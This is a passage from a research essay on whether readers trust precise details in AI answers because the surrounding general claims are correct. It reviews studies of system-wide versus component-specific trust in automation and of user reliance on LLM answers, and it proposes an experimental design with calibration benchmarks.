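| | General claim is a commonplace | General claim is a new synthesis |
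|---|---|---|
| Details recalled | General claims more accurate, as in an answer about Kuhn from memory | Both unreliable, as in a comparison of two obscure books from memory |
| Details copied | Both reliable, as in a summary of a famous paper | Details more accurate, as in a summary of new court filings |

Models can get many more reference details right by copying them from a database record. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested clibib, a program that fetches a paper's record from a database without using a language model. When the models revised their references against these records, the share of references that were correct in every field rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. The test somewhat favors clibib, because the researchers had used the same program to build much of their answer key. But it makes sense that a model would copy a page range more reliably than recall one.

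Even with web search, a model may find the wrong page, or find the right one and still fill in a field from memory. When the models searched and consulted clibib in a single stage, 4.8% of correct fields became wrong, compared with 0.8% when revision was a separate stage.

### Two meanings of "general"

The reversal is consistent with the rule that accuracy can't rise towards the finer end of a specificity ladder, because "general" has two meanings. A claim can be general because it is vague, as "the 1960s" is compared with "1962", or because it applies to more cases, as "the drug prevents headaches in adults" does compared with "the drug prevents headaches in men aged 20 to 30".

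A precise claim implies any vaguer version of it, so the vaguer version is at least as likely to be true. But a claim about a whole group implies the same claim about part of the group, so the broader claim is at most as likely to be true. If a drug prevents headaches in all adults, it prevents them in men aged 20 to 30, but it might work in those men and not in other adults. Suppose there is an 80% chance that it works in the young men and, if it does, a 70% chance that it also works in all other adults. The narrow claim is then 80% likely to be true and the broad one 56%.

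A summary that overgeneralises is therefore making a stronger claim than its source, even though it contains less detail, and correcting it means putting detail back in. "The drug prevented headaches in the men tested" is more specific than "the drug prevents headaches", and it is also more likely to be true. Similarly, "TikTok is dangerous" is a stronger claim than a report that the senator said so, which is accurate as long as the senator did say it.

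A program that scores specificity from wording alone will rate "adults" as coarser than "men aged 20 to 30" and wrongly label the overgeneralised claim as the cautious one. A tester should first work out which claim implies the other.

### True details and a false summary

Suppose a model summarises a small medical trial, made up for this example:

> The trial lasted four weeks and enrolled 120 men aged 20 to 30. Half of them took the drug. Their headache days fell from ten to seven. The drug prevents headaches in adults.

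According to the trial report, headache days also fell from ten to seven among the 60 men who took a placebo, a pill with no active ingredient. The researchers concluded that the drug had no measurable effect.

| | Atomic claim | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The trial lasted four weeks | Yes |
| 2 | It enrolled 120 people | Yes |
| 3 | They were men aged 20 to 30 | Yes |
| 4 | Half of them took the drug | Yes |
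| 5 | Headache days among those who took it fell from ten to seven | Yes |
| 6 | The drug prevents headaches in adults | No |

The answer's precision is 5/6, or 83%, even though its only conclusion is wrong. Padding the answer with more true details, such as the hospital's name, would raise its precision further.

The answer could even score 100% if its last sentence were "Headache days fell by 30% in the men who took the drug". That is true, since three is 30% of ten, so every claim would have support. Most readers would still conclude that the drug works, because the answer leaves out the placebo group. Splitting the answer into smaller claims can't reveal this omission, because the fault isn't in any of the claims. The usual measure of recall doesn't help either, because it gives equal weight to the hospital's name and the result in the placebo group.

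To catch such errors, a tester has to compare the whole answer with the whole source. Before seeing the model's answer, someone who has read the full report could write down its main conclusion and any facts a reader needs to understand that conclusion correctly. Other people could then read only the answer and write down what they think the trial found. If they write that the drug works, the summary has failed, even if every detail in it is correct.

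## How trust spreads between parts of an automated system

Names, page numbers and summaries in the same answer can differ widely in accuracy, but this does less harm if readers trust each kind of claim according to its past accuracy. Since the early 1990s, human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have run experiments on a similar problem. They give people a machine with several automated parts, make one part unreliable, and test whether people lose trust only in that part.

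Some people judge each part of an automated system by its own record (component-specific trust). Others treat all the parts as equally reliable (system-wide trust), so when one part fails, they trust the others less. Many people fall in between, distrusting the faulty part most but the sound parts a little too.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude of expecting a person or machine to help you reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and you could be let down. Trust can differ from reliance, which is a behavior. For example, someone may trust an aid but not use it because doing the job by hand is quicker.

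Lee and See use three terms for how well trust fits a machine. Calibration is how closely trust matches the machine's reliability. People who overtrust a machine expect more of it than it can do. Resolution is how much trust changes when reliability changes. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular part of the machine, or to its performance at a particular time.

A reader's confidence can match the accuracy of a whole answer but be wrong for each claim in it. Suppose half of an answer's claims are general and 90% accurate, and the other half are details and 60% accurate. The answer is 75% accurate overall, so a reader who is 75% confident in every claim trusts the general claims too little and the details too much.

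| Reader | Confidence in general claims | Confidence in details | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| B | 78% | 72% | 75% |
| C | 90% | 60% | 75% |

Reader A's trust has no specificity. Reader B separates the two kinds of claim but has poor resolution, because a 30-point difference in accuracy changes B's confidence by only 6 points. Only reader C is right about both kinds. A survey that asked how much people trust the whole answer would give the same result for all three.

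Trust should also be able to change from one reply to the next. A model may copy a page number from a database in one reply and recall another from memory in the next. A reader who adjusts for this would believe the first page number more than the second.

### One faulty aid among several gauges

In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) asked 36 people to watch two gauges during a simulated drone flight while also doing a tracking task. Each gauge had an automated aid, and one aid was more reliable than the other. Keller and Rice concluded that participants combined their experience of both aids into one estimate of the whole system's reliability instead of judging each aid separately.

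The same researchers also published a journal article on the question, *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009). *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) reports that the aids in that study were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, and that an unreliable aid lowered trust in the reliable one. It criticizes the study for its small sample from a single university and for using only two gauges, which meant that one bad aid made up half the system. Losing some trust in a system that is half faulty is not very surprising.

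A 2010 follow-up dropped the second task and used four gauges, three with perfect aids and one with an imperfect aid. The effect remained, so distraction can't be the whole explanation. Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011), in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, also used four gauges, with aids that were 70% or 100% reliable. Information and feedback about the aids improved performance, but how often participants agreed with each aid still showed largely system-wide trust.

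*Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (2013) tested a system of eight gauges, each with its own automated aid. One aid was 70% reliable and the other seven were perfect. The unreliable aid gave false alarms for some participants and missed real failures for others. The experiment measured compliance (acting when an aid raises an alarm) and reliance (here, leaving a gauge alone when its aid is silent). Both kinds of error made participants trust the seven perfect aids less, and false alarms had the larger effect on both measures.

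These experiments measured what participants did, and they could learn each aid's record. The perfect aids never failed, so any loss of trust in them was a mistake.

### Imagined failures on planes and in cars

Other studies asked people to imagine a failure. Mehta and Rice, in *System Wide Trust*, recruited 392 people online, half from India and half from the United States. Some read about an ordinary flight, while others read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake because the automation controlling them had failed. Everyone then rated their trust in the masks, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the video screens on a scale from −3 to +3. They also rated their trust in the pilot, the co-pilot, the flight attendants, the maintenance staff and the airline's chief executive.

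People who read about the failure rated the other four devices and the staff lower. *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*, an earlier survey with the same scenario, found that trust in most of the unrelated devices fell nearly as much as trust in the masks. Rice and colleagues found the same pattern among 94 people who read about the masks and 120 who imagined a rental car with a faulty low-fuel light. The people who imagined the car also lost trust in parts such as the power steering and the brakes.

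Emotion seems to explain much of the spread. Mehta and Rice asked how people felt about the scenario and estimated how much of the link between the failure and trust ran through those feelings. For Americans rating the four other devices, the link had a standardized strength of −0.52. The part running through emotion is the product of two steps, from failure to feeling and from feeling to trust:

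−0.766 × 0.515 = −0.39

That is about 75% of the total. The same calculation gives about half for Indian participants. Mehta and Rice didn't manipulate the feelings separately from the failure, so people may also have felt bad because they had lost trust. But Rice and colleagues also found that emotion mattered. They tested several personal characteristics, including age, gender and income, and only a tendency to feel negative when automated devices fail predicted who lost more trust in the other devices. It explained 21% of the variation in the plane scenario and 18% in the car scenario.

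These surveys are weaker evidence of a mistake than the gauge experiments. Participants knew nothing about the other devices' records, and a passenger who hears that one system has failed may reasonably suspect poor maintenance elsewhere. Rice and colleagues also warn that people may not do what they say they would, and that trained pilots might react differently.

### When trust stays with the failing part

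In some experiments, distrust hardly spread at all. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) reviews experiments from the early 1990s in which Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurization plant. One of the plant's three automated subsystems sometimes failed, and trust in it could change without affecting trust in the other two. Participants may have had time to learn each subsystem's record, since they used the plant over several days, whereas people in most later studies had less than an hour with a system.

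Experienced operators may also judge each part of a system separately. Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, describes an experiment in which Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and colleagues put 13 fighter pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator. Each pilot flew six scenarios with four drones, and in four of the scenarios one drone was unreliable. The pilots' trust in the reliable drones did not fall significantly. But with 13 pilots, only a large effect would be statistically significant, and Lyons calls for replication.

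Making the parts of a system look different doesn't seem to be enough to stop less experienced people's distrust of one part from spreading to the others. In an experiment by Kluck and colleagues, described by Lopez and colleagues, half the participants worked with four similar drones and half with drones that differed in color, size and wing shape. Distrust spread in both groups.

Lopez and colleagues varied the voices instead. They asked 82 students to set the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either by hand or by delegating a room to a voice assistant. Half the students heard one voice for all four rooms, and the rest heard a different named voice for each room. The assistants made no errors in the first 12 trials. In the next 48, the living-room automation worked only 60% of the time, while the automation in the other rooms still made no errors. Students rated their trust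 in each room's automation from 0 to 100 after each block of trials.

| Room | One voice: before | One voice: after | Four voices: before | Four voices: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room (failing) | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Bedroom | 45 | 68 | 46 | 42 |
| Kitchen | 46 | 65 | 45 | 43 |
| Dining room | 46 | 63 | 44 | 41 |

With four voices, trust changed significantly only for the living room. With one voice, trust changed for every room, which Lopez and colleagues interpret as system-wide trust. But trust in the three reliable rooms rose, whereas it would have fallen if distrust had spread from the living room. Judging by the gap in trust after the failures, students who heard one voice also distinguished the reliable rooms from the living room more sharply. They trusted the reliable rooms about 44 points more than the living room, compared with about 18 points for students who heard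 four voices.

Another explanation Lopez and colleagues consider is that these students were learning how good the reliable rooms were. That is plausible because the early ratings were low for automation that had made no errors. Students delegated each room in only about a third of the trials, so they had heard about four assistant reports on each room before the first rating. However, the students with four voices also had time to learn, and their trust in the reliable rooms didn't rise.

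The number of voices had no significant effect on how often students delegated a room. Across both groups, students used the living-room automation less after it began to fail and used the automation in the other rooms more. Most of that increase came from the one-voice group, where delegation of the reliable rooms rose from about 34% to 51% of trials, but the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

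Lopez and colleagues also suggest that people need some freedom before they can treat parts separately. Many of the studies that found system-wide trust used time limits or difficult tasks, which can leave people little choice but to accept or reject the automation as a whole. The students in the smart-home study had no deadline and could easily set the lights themselves.

### People who react in opposite ways

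Average trust can hide opposite changes in different people. Chung and Yang tested how people judge one automated teammate in the presence of another, and Purdue University's *New Paper on Individual Trust Bias Published in Human Factors* (2026) summarizes the results. Some participants showed assimilation, meaning their trust in one teammate moved towards their trust in the other. Some showed contrast, in which a bad teammate makes a good one look better, and others showed no bias. Assimilation was more common than contrast.

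This could explain some of the disagreement between studies. If 50 of 100 people lose 10 points of trust in a sound part, 30 gain 10 points and 20 don't change, the average falls by only 2 points. A researcher might conclude that trust hardly spreads, although 80 people misjudged the part. If more people showed contrast than assimilation, the average would rise, as it did with one voice in the smart home. Lopez and colleagues don't report how many students followed each pattern, so this explanation is a guess.

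### One model making many claims

A language model's answer comes from one system, in one style, on one page. A reader can't see which claims the model recalled easily and which it guessed. The answer is more like a single component with several functions than a row of separate gauges.

*Trust in automation. Part II* (1996) tested how distrust spreads in a simulated process-control task. Distrust in one function of an automatic component reduced trust in another function of the same component, but not in an independent component of the same system. If readers think of a model as one component, noticing a wrong date should lower their trust in the model's other claims.

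The smart-home results are a reason for caution about how much a single voice affects trust. One assistant spoke for all four rooms, and students still distinguished the failing room very clearly from the others. However, each report named its room, so students knew which part had failed. Prose, by contrast, rarely marks its details as a separate part with its own record of accuracy.

Unlike claims from one model, the aids in the gauge experiments were independent, so participants should have ignored the bad aid when judging the good ones. Because a model's claims are related, some trust carry-over between them is reasonable, as the first section explained, and it is a mistake only when it exceeds what the checked claims justify.

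### Errors that give no feedback

In the smart home, a voice told students after each delegated trial whether the lights were right. In the second block, students with one voice delegated the living room about 13 times, so they were told of roughly five failures. Readers get no such message about a wrong date in an AI answer. They have to look it up, and most have little reason to if the date looks normal.

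Readers therefore learn much more about the accuracy of general claims than of details. For example, someone who reads ten answers, each with five general claims and five details, might recognise 40 of the 50 general claims as correct but look up only two of the details. If the details are 70% accurate, about 15 of the 50 are wrong, yet about 49% of such readers would find no errors in the two they look up. Two details are too few for readers to base their trust in details on the model's record.

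Trust can also keep people from noticing errors. In *Trust in automation. Part II*, people who trusted the automation more monitored it less. A reader who trusts an answer because its general claims are sound may check fewer of its dates, find fewer errors and so keep trusting it.

The imagined-flight surveys come closer to this situation than the gauges do, because participants rated devices whose records they had never seen. Their ratings depended heavily on the one thing they knew, which was that there had been a failure. A reader who recognises an answer's theme has instead learnt that the answer got something right.

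### Trust spreading from good parts to bad

Most of these experiments measured how much a bad part lowered trust in a good one. In trust carry-over, claims that the reader has found correct instead raise trust in a detail that may be wrong. Earlier research reviewed in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) found that failures change trust much more than successes do, so the size of one effect is a poor guide to the size of the other. One correct claim should therefore raise trust less than one discovered error lowers it. But readers may find many correct claims for each error they discover, so the total effect of correct claims could still be large.

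If people really do form a single estimate for a whole system, as Keller and Rice concluded, trust must spread in both directions. A simple formula covers that case and those in between:

trust in a part = (1 − w) × the part's own reliability + w × the system's average reliability

Trust is component-specific when w is 0 and system-wide when w is 1. A negative w produces a contrast effect. The table shows the predicted trust when w is 1 and one aid is 70% reliable while the others are perfectly reliable.

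| Number of aids | Trust in every aid | Error for each perfect aid | Error for the 70% aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | −15 points | +15 points |
| 4 | 92.5% | −7.5 points | +22.5 points |
| 8 | 96.25% | −3.75 points | +26.25 points |

As the number of good aids grows, distrust of each good aid becomes a smaller problem and overtrust of the bad one becomes a larger problem. An answer with one wrong page number among many correct claims is like the eight-gauge case. On this model, the main danger is that the reader believes the wrong page number. Experiments on system-wide trust, however, have concentrated on the loss of trust in good parts.

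The formula is probably too simple because it gives failures and successes equal weight. Lopez and colleagues report that in the gauge studies, people lost less trust in the reliable parts than in the unreliable one, which means w was below 1. In the smart home, the trust rating for the living room fell to between 21 and 24 out of 100, although it worked 60% of the time and the other three rooms worked perfectly. Those ratings are not probabilities, however. We also can't tell whether the good rooms raised trust in the bad one, because there was no group for whom all four rooms failed equally often. To measure upward spread, a researcher would have to keep the faulty part the same and vary only the reliability of the parts around it.

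## Testing whether readers carry trust over to details

The equivalent test for an AI answer would keep a doubtful date the same and change only the claims around it. No published experiment appears to have done this. The closest, *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), varied how much of an answer was false. It showed 560 adults in the United States nine questions, each with an answer from GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Llama 3.1. Three answers were true, three were mostly true with a false addition, and three were plainly false. For a question about what happens if you swallow gum, the true answer was that it passes through the body undigested. The mostly true answer added that gum can often block the intestines and require medical attention. The plainly false answer was that gum wraps itself around the organs and causes uncontrollable laughter.

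Participants rated the accuracy of each answer from 1 to 5, and then their confidence in that rating. One group saw only the answers, a second also saw three Google results for each question, and a third ran their own searches.

| | True | False addition | Plainly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rating, no search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Accuracy rating, results supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
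| Accuracy rating, own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |
| Confidence, no search results | 3.91 | 3.53 | 3.74 |
| Confidence, results supplied | 4.09 | 3.57 | 3.68 |
| Confidence, own search | 4.32 | 3.73 | 3.90 |

Without search results, a false addition to a true answer lowered its accuracy rating by 0.32 points, about a third of the drop for a plainly false answer. Readers were least sure of their ratings for these mixed answers. Search results roughly doubled the gap between true and mixed answers, to 0.62 points when the researchers supplied the results and 0.74 when readers searched for themselves. About 91% of the search results contained a correct answer, but readers who had them still rated mixed answers above the middle of the scale. People who enjoy analytical thinking rated plainly false answers lower than other people did, but they did not rate mixed answers lower.

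This is good evidence that readers are poor at detecting a small falsehood in a sound answer, but it isn't yet evidence of carry-over. Each answer got a single rating, so a 4 could be a fair score from a reader who spotted the false claim about blockages and knew the rest was true, or it could come from a reader who found the false claim credible because the opening was true. The experiment also never put the same false addition after a wrong opening, the comparison that would reveal carry-over. And the example isn't about a fine detail, since "can often form a blockage" contains no date, name or number.

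### From one statement to the next

Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) came closer to testing this in an experiment with human speakers, reported in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*. They had 416 people read short scenarios in which someone makes two claims. In one, a nurse called Michael recommends either plenty to drink or valium, a sedative, for a severe cough. Later he says that a new medicine, Fluentem, can prevent heart attacks and strokes. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how convincing the second claim was. Two groups saw different first claims, and a third saw only the second claim.

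The second claim scored 0.64 points higher after an expected first claim than after an unexpected one. Nearly all of that difference came from the unexpected claims, which lowered the rating by 0.56 points (95% interval 0.12 to 0.98) compared with no first claim. Collins and colleagues consider this drop only suggestive. An expected claim raised the rating by just 0.09 points over the same baseline, which could easily be chance.

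A reasonable listener might well react this way. Almost anyone would recommend fluids for a cough, so that advice is weak evidence that Michael knows about heart drugs. Similarly, a correct theme for a famous book is weak evidence that a page number is right. If people read AI answers this way, a correct, well-known theme should raise their confidence in a date only slightly, and a garbled theme should lower it more. Readers could still be too confident in the date, but mostly because they started out confident.

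Krogulska, Izdebska and colleagues (2023), in *Whom to trust?*, gave people much more evidence about each source. They asked 72 students to judge 48 easy trivia statements and then 288 hard ones. Each easy statement appeared with an answer from one of two supposed earlier participants. One of these sources was right 83% of the time and the other 50%, no better than chance. The students got about 90% of the easy statements right, so they knew enough to tell the sources apart.

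On the hard statements, the students borrowed answers from both sources, and the small difference in how much they relied on each could be due to chance. Yet when the researchers asked afterwards which source had been more accurate, 47 of 71 students chose correctly. In a second experiment, students who had just studied the correct answers did rely more on the better source. In a third, with a day between studying and the test, the difference was again too small to be significant.

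These results are evidence against strong carry-over of trust from easy claims to hard ones, at least between separate trivia answers. They also show that asking people how much they trust a source may not reveal how much they rely on it, so a test of carry-over should ask readers about the details themselves.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes a similar design with AI, in which participants answer 30 reasoning questions and the researchers vary how often an AI adviser argues for the right answer on the early questions. In one conversation, an adviser that had been right four times talked a participant out of a correct answer. One case can't show that the adviser's early record was the cause. The design also tests whether trust carries over from one answer to the next, rather than between parts of the same answer.

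### Why precision sounds like knowledge

Detail may also persuade readers by itself. Someone might believe a date like "3 May 1962" because it is so exact, regardless of the rest of the answer.

Carrying trust over to details is sensible when the speaker is a person. Under the norm that Grice described, speakers who are unsure give a less specific answer. A friend who only half remembers a date is free to be vague and will tell you "some time in the early sixties", so if she gives you the day, she has probably looked it up or remembers it well.

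Precision is a weaker sign of accuracy when people cannot choose how precise to be. *Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Eyewitness Memory Reports in Autism* compared witnesses' free reports with the answers they gave when they had to be precise. Statements made with 100% confidence were about 90% accurate in free reports, but about 70% accurate when witnesses had to be precise. In these precise answers, statements made with 90% confidence were about 45% accurate. The pattern was the same for autistic and non-autistic witnesses.

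*Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context*, a review of how people judge other people's memories, reports that people in mock-trial studies found less detailed testimony less believable. The review warns that cues such as detail can mislead.

They are likely to mislead with language models, which resemble the witnesses who had to be precise. The usual tests reward models for guessing, and the Pythia models that Srinivas and colleagues studied strongly favored specific answers even about people who didn't exist. An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a friend and a model each know half of the dates you might ask about. The friend gives a full date 90% of the time when she knows it and 10% of the time when she doesn't. The model does so 95% of the time when it knows the date and 80% of the time when it doesn't. The chance that each one knows a date it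 has given in full is

friend: (0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 90%

model: (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 54%

A reader who judges the model as if it were the friend will be 36 percentage points too confident, even if the rest of the answer has no effect on their confidence.

### More detail and finer detail

Several experiments have found that people believe detailed AI answers more. In most of these experiments, though, a "detailed" answer is one that contains more information, not one that makes more exact claims.

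In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 people how likely factual statements were to be true, before and after showing them an AI answer. For opinions, they asked how much people agreed instead. The less detailed answers had one source, one fact and at most one statistic, while the more detailed ones had at least two of each. The researchers also varied the tone from hedged ("I'm not sure") to neutral to emphatic ("undoubtedly").

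More detail multiplied the odds that participants changed sides by about 2.4 and moved their beliefs about 3.7 points further towards the AI's position on a 100-point scale. A neutral tone multiplied the odds of changing sides by about 2.1 compared with a hedged tone. An emphatic tone had no significant effect on those odds, but it moved beliefs about 3.4 points further than a hedged tone did. An emphatic tone was therefore no more persuasive than a neutral one.

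The AI was always right about the factual statements, and participants' accuracy on them rose from 63% to 80% after they read its answers. Two sources and two statistics are also better evidence than one of each, so people had good reason to find them more convincing. The experiment shows that adding detail makes an answer more persuasive, but it doesn't show that the answer becomes more persuasive than it should be, or that a more precise detail, such as "3 May 1962" instead of "1962", is more convincing.

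In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight hard questions, each with two possible answers. Participants also saw replies from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. Each reply came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

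| Reply included | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without sources, an explanation increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. It also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta was wrong, 65% wanted to ask one after seeing the answer alone, compared with 28% after seeing it with an explanation. Sources without an explanation increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because Kim and colleagues used only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answer often sounded more plausible.

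In this experiment, supporting details made people believe the main answer more. Trust carry-over is the opposite effect, in which readers would trust details they can't judge because they trust the claims they can. Both effects could happen in the same answer, so a test has to measure belief in each claim separately.

Three of the 12 wrong replies also had explanations that contradicted the answer. For example, participants read that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put Brazil's share at about half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the contradictory replies, compared with 83.3% of the wrong replies whose explanations were consistent. Some readers evidently noticed the contradictions, but most still accepted the answer. The comparison is weak because Kim and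 colleagues didn't create the contradictions themselves, and the three questions may have differed from the other nine in other ways.

Other studies have similar findings. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), many participants trusted the worse of two answers when it was clearer, more detailed or easier to act on. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes earlier work in which people overestimated a model's accuracy when they saw its usual explanations. In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024), a small study of software help, 14 of 16 users assumed that one assistant was right because its reply was well formatted. One of them said the reply was "more specific" and gave step-by-step directions. Another participant kept trusting ChatGPT after it recommended a menu option that didn't exist.

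None of these studies changed only how specific a claim was. They make it plausible that precise details persuade readers without any trust carrying over from general claims, but they can't show how large that effect is.

### How often readers check

Readers who look up a date no longer have to rely on the rest of the answer. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) used a browser extension to record which pages 199 people opened while answering six hard questions. A chatbot suggested an answer to each question and was right about half the time. One question was which year a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The correct answer was 2009, and the chatbot's wrong answer was 2000.

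Most participants checked either every answer or none. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened at least one page that wasn't an AI tool for every one of the six questions, 63 never opened one, and 54 did so for only some questions. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check. Participants were not detectably more likely to check wrong answers than correct ones. Only 1% of the non-AI pages they opened came from the chatbot's own links.

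In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of 308 participants never clicked on a source, and participants clicked on one in only 26% of the cases where they could. Everyday readers probably check even less, since the participants had a search button below the chatbot, received a small reward for accuracy, and knew that an extension was recording their visits. When the chatbot, Theta, was wrong, participants who clicked got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Some of that difference may be due to the kind of person who clicks.

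Yazan and colleagues also found what looks like carry-over. Participants who felt more familiar with a question's topic agreed more often with wrong answers. Each standard deviation increase in familiarity multiplied the odds of agreeing by about 1.5. Readers who recognise the topic may feel confident that the whole answer is right. But the wrong answers were common errors taken from search results, so participants who knew a little about the topic may have already seen them.

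Finding a fault doesn't always make readers more careful. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), some participants saw answers with randomly chosen citations, and those who checked one didn't give the next few answers significantly lower trust ratings. When *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked people how false AI answers had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a slight drop and 31% a large one. One participant extended this doubt to every answer, writing that, after seeing an example, "every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure".

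### An experiment within one answer

A direct test of carry-over could work like this:

1. The researchers collect several hundred real answers from one model and check every claim. They record how often the details are right in answers whose general claims are right, and how often in answers whose general claims are wrong.
2. They choose about 40 of the answers for the experiment. A pilot study confirms that most readers can judge the general claims but not the details.
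3. They write three versions of each answer, with exactly the same details. One version has the right general claims, one has general claims that are recognisably wrong, and one has the details alone.
4. They assign readers to versions at random and ask how likely each claim is to be true, from 0% to 100%.

For Kuhn's book, the right version would open with normal science and revolutions. The wrong version would open with the claim that science grows only by adding new facts to old ones, which anyone who has heard of a "paradigm shift" should doubt. Both would then give the same publisher, year, edition and page number. A fourth version could open with true general claims that few readers can judge, such as the outline of a chapter on the history of chemistry. If that version raised belief in the page number as much as the familiar theme did, the increase would come from the extra text and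 not from readers recognizing it.

The experiment should show readers false details at the rate found in real answers. If it showed only false details, any belief above 0% would look excessive, even though readers had no way to know that every detail was false.

A reader who sees several answers may also judge later ones by earlier ones. Telling readers that each answer comes from a different unnamed model would reduce this problem. The researchers should report results separately for the first answer each reader sees.

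Asking people to rate every claim could change how they read. Nahar and colleagues mention earlier research in which people who had rated the accuracy of a single news headline became better at telling true headlines from false ones. A second group should therefore read the answers without rating anything, then choose which claims to look up, with each lookup taking a little time or money. If carry-over affects what people do, this group should look up fewer details when the general claims are right.

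Payment can encourage honest ratings. Under a standard rule, readers lose an amount proportional to (p − x)², where p is the probability they give and x is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. For details that are right 80% of the time, (p − x)² averages 0.160 for a reader who answers 80% and 0.174 for one who answers 92%. Answering 80% gives the lowest average loss.

### The reasonable benchmark

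Some carry-over is justified, so the experiment needs a standard for how much is too much. The natural standard is the accuracy of details in real answers of the same kind. If details are right 80% of the time when the general claims are right, readers' average confidence in the details should be 80%, and an average of 92% is 12 percentage points too high.

Those 12 points aren't necessarily all carry-over, because readers may already be overconfident about details that they see alone. Carry-over is the change in belief that the general claims produce:

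actual carry-over = belief in details after right general claims − belief in details alone

justified carry-over = accuracy of details in answers with right general claims − accuracy of details in all answers

excess carry-over = actual carry-over − justified carry-over

Suppose details are right 75% of the time across all answers and 80% of the time in answers whose general claims are right. On average, readers put the chance that a detail is right at 80% when they see it alone and at 92% after they see right general claims. The actual carry-over is 12 points and the justified carry-over is 5, so the excess is 7. After seeing the general claims, readers are overconfident by 12 points in total (92% against 80%), and the 5 points not explained by excess carry-over were there before they saw any general claims (80% against 75%).

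The benchmark for wrong general claims must also come from real answers, not the edited ones. Every version in the experiment has the same details, so their accuracy doesn't vary. But if real answers with garbled themes tend to have less accurate page numbers, a reader who sees a garbled theme is right to suspect the page number. We can't assume that they do. According to the review of how people judge other people's memories, an inconsistency in a witness's testimony reveals "little or nothing" about the accuracy of the rest. In AI answers, the accuracy of details may be more closely related to the accuracy of general claims, or hardly related at all.

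The benchmark also has a margin of error. For an accuracy of 80% estimated from 200 details, the margin is about 5.5 points either way, nearly as large as the excess in the example. With 1,600 details it falls to about 2 points, or somewhat more because errors cluster within answers. Names, dates and page numbers need separate benchmarks, since 80% confidence may be too low for a publisher's name and far too high for a page number.

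Readers who have never used the model can't be expected to know these rates, so a belief of 92% may be a reasonable guess, although it is 12 points too high. To find out whether readers can do better, the researchers could give half of them a practice round that shows them which details were right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* similarly compares participants who see the correct answer after each question with participants who don't.

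### Telling the explanations apart

Excess carry-over, persuasion by detail and plain inattention could all produce a belief of 92% after right general claims, so the other versions of the answer are needed to tell them apart. The table shows the pattern each would produce on its own when the detail is a full date. The assumptions are that three-quarters of real answers have the right general claims, that full dates are 80% accurate in those answers and 60% accurate in the rest (75% overall), and that the year alone is 85% accurate.

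| | Full date alone | Full date after right general claims | Full date after wrong general claims | Year alone | The wrong general claims themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justified belief | 75% | 80% | 60% | 85% | 5% |
| Excess carry-over | 75% | 92% | 40% | 85% | 5% |
| Persuasion by detail | 87% | 92% | 72% | 85% | 5% |
| Inattention | 92% | 92% | 92% | 92% | 92% |

If readers carry over too much trust, their belief in the date is reasonable when they see it alone, but rises too far after a right general claim and falls too far after a wrong one. The results of Collins and colleagues suggest that wrong general claims may lower belief more than right ones raise it. The experiment therefore needs a group that sees only the details. Without it, researchers couldn't tell whether a large gap between the right and wrong versions came entirely from justified suspicion of the wrong one.

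If detail itself persuades readers, they will believe the full date too strongly in every version, but the general claims will still change their belief by the right amount. The clearest sign would be one group of readers believing "3 May 1962" more strongly than another group believes "1962". The full date can't be more likely to be right than the year it contains, so at least one group must be poorly calibrated. Different people have to rate the full date and the year, because a reader who saw both would probably notice the inconsistency.

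Carry-over depends on readers noticing whether the general claims are right, so it is essential to check how they rate those claims. Inattentive readers give much the same probability to everything, including general claims they could have recognised as wrong. If readers give a wrong theme a 92% chance of being right, their belief in the date isn't evidence of carry-over.

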